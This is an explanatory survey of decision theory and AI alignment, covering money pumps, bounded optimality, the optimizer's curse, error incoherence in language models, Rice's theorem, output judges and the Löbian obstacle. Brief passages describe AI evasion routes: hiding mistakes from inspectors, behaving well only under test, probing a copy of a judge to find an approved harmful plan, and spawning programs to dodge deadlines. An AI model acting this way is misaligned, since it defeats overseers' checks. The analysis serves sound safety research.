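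- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble that might give A to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

According to the argument, an agent that breaks one of these conditions is open to a sure loss. Developers, and perhaps the agent itself, have reason to remove such weaknesses, so a sufficiently advanced AI will act like a maximizer.

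Some philosophers reject the argument for completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a manuscript. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the painting once $1 was added. But it may still have no preference, because the two are too different to compare so finely. Such an agent might trade the painting and $1 for the manuscript, then trade the manuscript for the painting alone, and so lose $1. It can avoid this money pump by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down, even though no single utility function can represent its preferences.

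The policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down. The proof that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences also assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming.

Continuity has a different problem, because nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate it. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however tiny, which may be foolish but isn't a sure loss.

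An advanced AI may also have little reason to remove every weakness. A board of three directors that votes by majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each director's preferences are consistent. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because the cycle rarely does them much harm. Fraudsters usually lie, make threats or use better information, all of which also work on a perfect maximizer.

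Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion predicts very little. The agent that bought the drinks counts as a maximizer if it values juice most at noon, coffee most at one o'clock and tea most at two. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Predicting that an AI would make endless paperclips requires some knowledge of its goals, which the theorem does not provide.

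### The cost of finding inconsistencies

A loop of three drinks is easy to notice, but an agent that makes thousands of choices may find it harder to check them all. Economists face this problem when they look for money pumps in shopping records. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which a shopper spends 11 on one basket when a second would have cost 8. Later, at different prices, the shopper spends 9 on the second basket when the first would have cost 7. Both times the shopper chose the more expensive basket, so a trader could in principle extract (11 − 8) + (9 − 7) = 5, a quarter of the total spending.

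Twenty-five shopping trips can form about 1.2 trillion different loops of exactly ten trips. Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that calculating the exact average loss over all inconsistent loops is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve many problems that most experts believe have no fast solution. But they found a fast way to calculate the largest and smallest losses, and Kader estimates the average by random sampling. For 396 households with inconsistent choices, this took seconds. An agent with a record of its choices could therefore find its worst inconsistency without checking every loop.

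Avoiding every inconsistency that depends on unproved logical facts would take logical omniscience, so a bounded agent has to decide which checks are worth making. Suppose a check costs $2 of computing time and has a 1 percent chance of finding a mistake that would lose $100. The agent should skip it, because it saves only $1 on average. If a rival could exploit the same mistake 100 times, the check would save $100 on average and be worth making. This suggests that capable agents will be most consistent where mistakes would cause large losses or opponents are looking for them.

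Theorists have also proposed standards of rationality that a bounded agent can meet. The market designed by Garrabrant and colleagues only has to resist exploitation by traders that compute efficiently. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Roughly, its agent considers hypotheses that predict high rewards, tests each efficiently computable one infinitely often, and follows those that yield the rewards they predict. The agent learns to value a lottery at its expected reward, much as a maximizer would, even if the results come from a calculation that only looks random. It doesn't need logical omniscience to do this, but it may take a very long time to learn.

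### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that theorists should look for the best program instead of the best action, because finding the best action can take too long. Shannon's exhaustive chess program, for example, might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move. Choosing the best set of calculations for each move also takes time, so it does not solve the problem.

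They call a program bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine:

l* = argmax(l) V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, E is the set of environments it might face, and V is the average utility that program l achieves in those environments. The time the program spends thinking affects this average like any other part of its behaviour.

Their main example is a machine that sorts mail. It has to read the address on each letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives, or it jams. Suppose a quick rule takes 1 second and scores an average of 0.4 per letter, a careful rule takes 6 seconds and averages 0.9, and a jam scores 0.

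| When the next letter arrives | Best program | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always after 5 seconds | Quick rule only | 0.4 |
| Always after 8 seconds | Careful rule only | 0.9 |
| At a random time within 10 seconds | Quick rule, then careful rule if there is time | 0.51 |

In the last case, either rule alone would score only 0.36. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, as in the first two cases, the best program of this kind is always a single fixed rule. That program never calculates an expected utility, although its designer may have done so.

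Cognitive scientists apply a similar idea, resource rationality, to people. They ask whether a habit or rule of thumb that looks irrational might be a good use of limited time and attention.

Stopping early can also be a good use of resources. Suppose an agent examines options one at a time. Each option's value is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and each examination subtracts 0.02 from the agent's total. If the best option so far is worth a, examining another improves on it by (1 − a)²/2 on average. This is less than 0.02 once a is above 0.8, so the agent should take the first option worth more than 0.8, which takes five examinations on average to find. If each examination subtracts only 0.0002, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the average rises to 50 examinations. The same kind of agent will therefore behave more like a maximizer as computing uses less of its resources.

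Limits on memory can have a larger effect on an agent's behaviour. When two unbounded agents play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, they always defect. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players can mostly cooperate if their memories are small enough compared with the number of rounds.

An agent's goals can still be unsafe, because the utility in the formula measures what the designer asked for, which may differ from what the designer wanted. If the mail sorter's score counted only jams, the best program might drop every letter into the same bin. A more capable AI could develop a habit of hiding its mistakes from inspectors because doing so raised its score in training, even if it never worked out why.

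Real systems are also unlikely to be exactly bounded-optimal, because training can find a good program without finding the best one. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which of them plays the best chess.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent that does compare many plans still has to rely on estimates of their value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if an agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, the plan will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are not biased. This happens because a plan can come first by being overestimated as well as by being good.

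The effect is easiest to see when all the plans are equally good. Suppose each has a true value of 0, and the errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect is general. Let A be the plan with the highest estimate and B the plan that is truly best. Then

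estimate(A) − true(A) ≥ estimate(A) − true(B) ≥ estimate(B) − true(B)

The first step holds because no plan is truly better than B, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than A. The last quantity is zero on average, so the first quantity cannot be negative on average.

The agent may still be choosing well. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that the curse is the agent's excessive optimism about its choice. If three plans have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this overestimate as 0.22, which *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes to an error in the simulation.

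An agent that stops searching early is still subject to the optimizer's curse. If every plan is truly worth 0 and the agent takes the first one it estimates to be worth more than 1, it overestimates that plan's value by about 1.5 on average.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the agent already knew about plans of that kind. If true values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the estimate's error has standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

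μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − μ)

This correction shrinks each estimate towards the mean, and shrinks noisy estimates the most. Suppose μ is 0 and τ is 1. A familiar plan has an estimate of 2 and a σ of 0.5, so its corrected value is 1.6. An unusual plan has an estimate of 3 and a σ of 2, so its corrected value is 0.6. The agent should choose the familiar plan, even though the unusual plan had the higher original estimate.

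The correction removes the curse if μ, τ and σ are right. Ben-Haim asks where an agent would get these numbers. An AI considering a kind of plan that nobody has tried might have little basis for estimating them, and if it underestimated σ, it would still be too optimistic.

A maximizer that misjudges plans can do harm that an omniscient agent with the same goal would avoid. Suppose an AI wants exactly what people want. Leaving things alone is worth 0, and every drastic plan it considers is actually worth −1. An omniscient agent would do nothing. If the AI's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and it doesn't correct them, it has a 16 percent chance of acting when it considers one plan. The chance rises to 82 percent with ten plans and almost 100 percent with a hundred. More computing power makes this AI more dangerous if it considers more plans without judging them any better.

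### Systematic and random errors in language models

Errors can also be random from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split the error on a task into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 6 half the time and 10 the other half. Its average answer is 8, so the squared bias is 4. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is also 4. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance, which here is one half.

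The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in summer 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they divided attempts at the same task into a longer and a shorter half, the longer attempts had more random errors, even though both halves were about equally successful.

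Among the Qwen3 models, the share of error that was random (variance) rather than systematic (bias) fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size than variance did.

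Averaging E answers made the variance (the random part of the error) fall in proportion to 1/E, as one would expect from statistics, and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often cannot use this method, because it cannot take back an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs consistently pursuing a goal they weren't trained to pursue. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of error that is random. A model that almost never failed would score close to 1 if its few errors were random, while a broken program that always gave the same wrong answer would score 0. Commenting on the post, a member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing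 had overstated what the results implied.

RobertM also distinguishes a lack of ability from a tendency to pursue the wrong goal. The small networks had a large bias because they could not follow the path to the lowest point, not because they were aiming for a different one. Another possible explanation for the result on longer reasoning is that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers look plausible. The pattern would then come partly from the questions.

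Varied behaviour can also serve a constant goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night seems unpredictable to someone who records only the windows, even if he steals the same kind of thing each time. Most of the tests had a known right answer, so they could not show whether a model with a hidden goal would pursue it consistently when it had the chance.

The results are better evidence about how the models made mistakes on long tasks than about what goals more capable models will have. Hägele and colleagues also worry about training that rewards the wrong thing. As models become more capable, they may make fewer random errors and follow their training objective more closely. If that objective differs from what the developers intended, the difference would eventually account for most of the remaining error.

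## Predicting an agent more capable than oneself

Developers want to find out whether an AI has the wrong objective before it is powerful enough to do serious harm. To do this, they may have to predict a system more capable than they are. An AI that designs its own successor has a similar problem, because it must decide whether to hand over control to a system whose choices it cannot work out in advance.

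### Forecasting the winner without the moves

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example. An amateur can't predict every move Stockfish will make, since they could then play as well as Stockfish by copying its moves, but they can easily predict that Stockfish will win. If Stockfish gives up a rook for no visible reason, the amateur should suspect a trap, because Stockfish can work out more of what follows from the rules than they can.

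Chess ratings show how little information this kind of forecast needs. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 0.99. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The ratings come from past results, so the forecaster doesn't have to understand the moves.

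The forecast requires knowing the agent's goal. If someone had secretly set Stockfish to lose as quickly as possible, the amateur would wrongly predict that it would win. The forecast also requires knowing that the agent is competent enough for the situation, since Stockfish would lose to a grandmaster if it started with only its king and pawns.

Stockfish's programmers chose its goal, and it has played a huge number of games. People may know much less about an advanced AI's goal, and the AI may have no record in the situations that matter most. They could be confident that it would achieve its goal without knowing what that goal is, just as a bystander can be confident that a taxi driver will find the destination without knowing where the taxi is going.

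### Finding out the goal

In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than aligning them. Overseers need to know whether the system's behaviour will tend to lead to acceptable outcomes, though they do not need to predict every output. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that giving the AI the right utility function, which some people hope would avoid this problem, does not help on any of the usual views of what a utility function is.

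On one view, a utility function summarizes what a system tends to do. For example, saying that rabbits like carrots means that they usually eat them. Overseers would then have to predict a system's behaviour before they could know its utility function.

On another view, a system learns its utility function in training. Suppose developers train a robot to find a red square in a maze. It might learn to find the square or to prefer red floors, and both would produce the same behaviour in training. A robot that prefers red floors might start painting the ground if it later gets red paint, and the developers would have needed some way to predict this.

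The last possibility is that engineers write the utility function directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that knowing such a function would solve the prediction problem, but point out that today's most capable systems are not built this way. Developers know the error that training reduces, but knowing this helps little in predicting what the trained system will do in new situations.

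This is a good argument against assuming that an AI has the goal its developers intended, but it does not show that they must forecast everything the AI does to learn its goal. They could examine its internal workings, compare systems trained in different ways, or test it where it can do little damage. Each method gives some evidence, though a capable AI might recognize a test and behave well until it was over.

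### Why a better model of the world can make prediction harder

A follow-up essay, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, tries to show that an agent can never predict a sufficiently more intelligent one. An agent's actions depend on its model of the world, and a more intelligent agent has a better model. To predict its actions, a less intelligent agent would have to reproduce that better model using its own worse one, which the essay calls a contradiction.

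Many predictions about a more capable agent do not require a complete model of it. A patient knows far less medicine than a doctor but can predict that the doctor will not prescribe arsenic for a headache. Greater competence can even make an agent easier to predict. A child adding up a long bill could get many different totals, while a good accountant will get the right one, which anyone can find with a calculator.

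The essay makes a better point about goals. A small error in an AI's goal may do little harm while the AI is weak, but much more once it can pursue that goal effectively. For example, suppose a factory's AI maximizes output, x, but people also care about pollution, which grows faster than output. The value to people is

x − x² / 20

| Output the AI can achieve | Value to people |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 |
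| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 40 | −40 |

The AI's goal is the same in every row. Tests at an output of 5 or 10 would suggest that making the AI more capable helped. The essay cites a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showing that pursuing an incomplete goal far enough makes people worse off without limit, under certain assumptions. Overseers of more capable systems therefore need more accurate knowledge of the goal, unless they can correct it along the way.

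### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that certainty about an intelligent system's safety is impossible. In their view, an agent has to weigh the reasons for and against an action to find out what it will decide, so it cannot be certain of the result in advance. If a fairly simple method could predict with certainty whether an AI would decide to do something harmful, a sufficiently intelligent AI could use the method on itself and learn what it will decide without deliberating. Since they think this is impossible, they conclude that no such method exists.

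They do not prove that deliberation cannot be cut short, and an agent can sometimes be certain of one fact about its decision without knowing the rest. Someone entering a restaurant may not know what they will order, but they know they will not get a dish the kitchen cannot make. Similarly, an AI whose only connection to the world is a two-position switch can be certain that it will not choose a third position, however long it deliberates. Wolpert's theorems also rule out only a guarantee of being right about everything.

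Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument does not apply to probabilistic predictions. People can often predict their own decisions well, for example that they will not have ice cream for dinner. But the two authors want any probabilistic method to come with a proven margin of error, because the stakes are so high. They also appeal to the "good regulator theorem", which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for an advanced AI would then be as complex as the AI, and just as hard to trust.

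A controller needs information about the quantity it controls, which may be a small part of the whole system. For example, Kostina and colleagues' controller keeps an unstable system in range with one bit of information per step and no model of what causes the disturbances. Similarly, a guard can keep a brilliant prisoner in a cell without understanding the prisoner's thoughts, but the guard must know about every way out.

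Kuhn's *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* is a shorter version of the argument. Readers replied that most alignment researchers had given up on guarantees long ago, and that an unpredictable AI is not necessarily unsafe. Kuhn answered that not knowing an AI's goals is reason enough for caution. He compared intelligence to fire, which people made useful by choosing where to burn it.

### Rice's theorem

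No checker can read an AI's code and correctly report, for all possible AI programs, whether the AI could ever do something forbidden, so overseers cannot rely on one for certainty about every AI. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers every property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others do not.

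The idea of the proof is to turn a safety checker into a solution to Turing's halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a program will ever perform a certain unsafe action.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program that runs P in isolation, so that P cannot perform the unsafe action itself, and performs the action once P has stopped.
3. The new program performs the unsafe action if and only if P stops.
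4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether P stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

Overseers need to check particular programs, and the theorem doesn't rule that out, as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) points out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER was replying to Alfonseca and colleagues, who had used the theorem to argue that nobody could ensure that a superintelligence was safe. No algorithm can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved that a whole operating system does what its specification requires.

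A checker can also avoid Rice's theorem by sometimes answering "I don't know". It would reject some safe programs, and their developers would have to rewrite them in a form it could verify. Similarly, a building inspector might reject any design whose strength the engineers cannot calculate, even though some of those buildings would be safe.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a generally intelligent system can probably run any program, so its developers would have to show that it never runs an unpredictable one. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. Even if the AI does, its developers may be able to limit the programs' effects. For example, an ordinary operating system can stop programs that nobody has analysed from changing each other's memory. It checks every attempt, so it doesn't need to predict whether a program will make one.

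Turing's and Gödel's theorems show that some questions about a sufficiently powerful AI have no general method of solution. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from these theorems that any such AI will be unpredictable. The theorems don't establish this, because the questions that matter to the AI's overseers may not be among the ones that lack a general method.

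### Machines designed to be checked

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI from parts and operations that developers have proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. Its argument starts from the fact that a standard neural network always finishes its calculation, because it performs a fixed number of simple steps such as addition and multiplication. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs. An input of only 40 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible values, more than an Earth-sized computer at Lloyd's limit could test in the age of the universe.

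One proposal is to filter the network's outputs. A second program, the judge, checks each output before the system releases it. If the judge accepts the output, the system releases it. Otherwise, the system releases a default output that the judge is known to accept. Every released output is therefore one the judge accepts, and proving this doesn't require understanding how the network works.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is specifying what the judge should approve. The default output also has to be safe in every situation. Doing nothing is usually safe for a chatbot, but an autopilot that does nothing during a landing could cause a fatal crash.

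AI agents run a network repeatedly, and a preprint of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) explains that each run may finish while the agent as a whole goes on forever. The judge may also approve each output separately and miss their combined effect. For example, a judge that allows any payment under $1,000 would let an agent spend a million dollars in small payments.

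Melo and colleagues propose making the whole agent stop after a limited number of steps, in one of a few final states (perhaps 32) that specialists could inspect. They acknowledge that an agent that always stops is not necessarily aligned. Stopping only makes it possible in principle to check the agent's behaviour, and the check may still take far too long.

### Why a reasoner cannot simply trust its successor

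An AI choosing a successor might also want a proof that the successor is safe. It cannot get one by predicting each of the successor's actions, since the successor is useful partly because it will find actions that its maker could not. The maker has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor makes decisions, as people do when they trust Stockfish to win. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call this requirement the Vingean principle in *Understanding Trust*.

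In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study a cautious agent that has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. The agent takes a different action only if it has a proof in some formal system T that the action is at least as good as the fallback. If T proves only true statements, the agent never does worse than the fallback.

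This looks like an ideal design for a successor too. But suppose the agent wants to prove that it is safe to build a successor with the same design and the same system T:

1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that it will either use the fallback or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If the successor uses the fallback, nothing is lost.
3. If it takes another action, the agent knows that T contains a proof that the action is good enough. The agent still has to show that what T proves is true.
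4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can already prove.
5. The agent does not know which action the successor will choose, so it would need this guarantee for every possible action. T would then have to prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, including the terrible ones.

The agent therefore cannot approve the successor, even though the two have the same design. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

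The statement "0 = 1" shows why T cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Proving "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that T contains no contradiction, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The agent's designers could add a rule that lets T trust itself, but this would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show what could go wrong with an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a button at some time. The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either would achieve its goal, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. An agent that cannot trust its future self has no proof that waiting is safe, so it presses the button immediately.

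### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's partial solution uses a series of proof systems. The lowest, T₀, is standard mathematics, and each higher system adds the assumption that everything the one below it proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀ and cannot justify building another. Starting higher allows more successors, but each must still use a weaker system than its maker.

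Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising series that never runs out, so the rewrites can continue indefinitely. Each agent can trust a successor that uses the next system in the series, but only about statements that some condition holds at every time t, where a computer can check the condition for any given t. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" is such a condition if the world itself is computable. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have the right form, because no check at any time could show that it is false. Adding a deadline, such as noon, solves this problem.

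The method can also work for an agent that maximizes total reward, as long as distant rewards count for less. Suppose each day's reward is between 0 and 1, and its weight halves every day, starting at ½ on the first day. Together, the rewards after day 10 can then add at most 1/1,024 to the total. The agent can compare two plans by making claims about longer and longer finite periods, because it knows the most that the remaining time could add.

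*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. This makes the problem much easier, because the original agent still decides what to do with the successor's conclusions. People could likewise ask an advanced AI for proofs that a simple program can check.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid Löb's theorem altogether. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that, in the long run, current prices in the logical induction market match the market's expectation of its later prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a related form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on its later price for a statement being above 90 cents, the market's price for that statement today is about 90 cents or more. The market can estimate its later prices only to limited precision,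 which helps it avoid paradoxes.

This type of trust is about beliefs, but a successor could have more accurate beliefs than its maker and still want something different. Demski and colleagues therefore ask when an agent that maximizes expected utility would have no reason to change how it makes decisions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

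Some of the assumptions Demski and colleagues make are reasonable, such as that the environment rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think, but others are very demanding. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent has to know how good its future choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare the second requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They expect a version for agents with limited computing power to still be unrealistic at first.

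Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the proof-based approach because results about probabilities seem strong enough. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives another reason to doubt the importance of proof. A proof about the physical world has to assume some probabilities about that world, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. But Fallenstein and Soares cite a probabilistic system in which the agent can still put off pressing the button forever.

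### What this means for goal preservation

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to want successors that share its goal. Löb's theorem makes it harder for the agent to be sure that a particular successor shares that goal, but it doesn't remove the reason to want one that does.

An agent that insisted on proof might refuse to improve itself. This would protect its goal from its own mistakes, but a less cautious rival could overtake it. An agent that accepts some risk has to weigh it against the benefits. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.5 if it stays as it is, 0.9 if it builds a successor with the same goal, and 0 if the successor's goal is different. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of a different goal is below about 44 percent. An agent that cares only about its present goal could therefore knowingly take a large risk of creating a successor that doesn't share it.

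Small risks also add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 1 percent chance of changing the goal, the original goal has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rewrites. If the risk is 0.1 percent per rewrite, the goal's chance of surviving is 90 percent. The argument that agents will try to preserve their goals is therefore much stronger than the argument that they will succeed.

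An AI building a more capable successor may have some advantages over people, since it could copy parts of itself exactly, run many tests, and perhaps give the successor an explicit statement of its goal. But if its goal exists only as a pattern in a trained neural network, the AI may be as unsure as its developers about what the goal is and whether further training would change it. Blandfort and Pawar found that current models know little about how they differ from one another, so introspection may not help much. Such an AI might have a reason to delay building a successor until it understood alignment better.

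### Good outcomes or checkable constraints

Asking an AI to bring about good outcomes requires very different predictions from giving it rules that overseers can check it is following as it works.

| Instruction | What someone must know to check it |
|---|---|
| Make the company as valuable as possible in ten years | The long-term effects of each plan |
| Never do anything that leads to a death | Every later effect of each action |
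| Spend no more than $1,000 in total | The amount spent so far |
| Stop after 10,000 steps | The number of steps taken |

The second instruction requires as much foresight as the first, even though it sounds like a constraint. In a chaotic world, almost any action might change who is involved in a traffic accident years later, so an AI that took that instruction literally could never be sure that an action was allowed. The last two instructions need only a running count, which a simple program can keep even if the AI is far more intelligent than its overseers.

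An outcome goal covers situations that nobody thought of. An AI that understands why its overseers want a bridge can change the design if it finds that the ground is soft, while a fixed list of rules might include nothing about soft ground. But neither the AI nor its overseers can foresee all the effects of an ambitious plan. Because of the optimizer's curse, the AI has also probably overestimated the benefits of the plan that looks best.

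A constraint can fail by allowing something harmful that the people who wrote it did not anticipate. A more capable AI is more likely to find such a gap if it searches for ways around the rules. Suppose a judge mistakenly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If an AI proposes a single harmful plan, the judge will probably reject it. If the AI can first privately test 5,000 different harmful plans on a copy of the judge, and the judge's mistakes are independent, it has a 99 percent chance of finding one that the judge will approve.

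The rules also need to cover whatever the AI creates. Melo and colleagues suggest making the penalty for running past a deadline larger than any reward the AI could earn. But the AI could start another program to pursue its goal, then stop in time to avoid the penalty. A limit on the computer's total activity would be harder to evade, because it would apply to both programs.

Constraints work best when harm has to pass through something people can measure and block, such as a bank account or a network connection. They are much less useful for an AI whose job is to advise people. A filter can count the words in the advice, but detecting manipulation requires understanding the advice and predicting how it will affect the reader.
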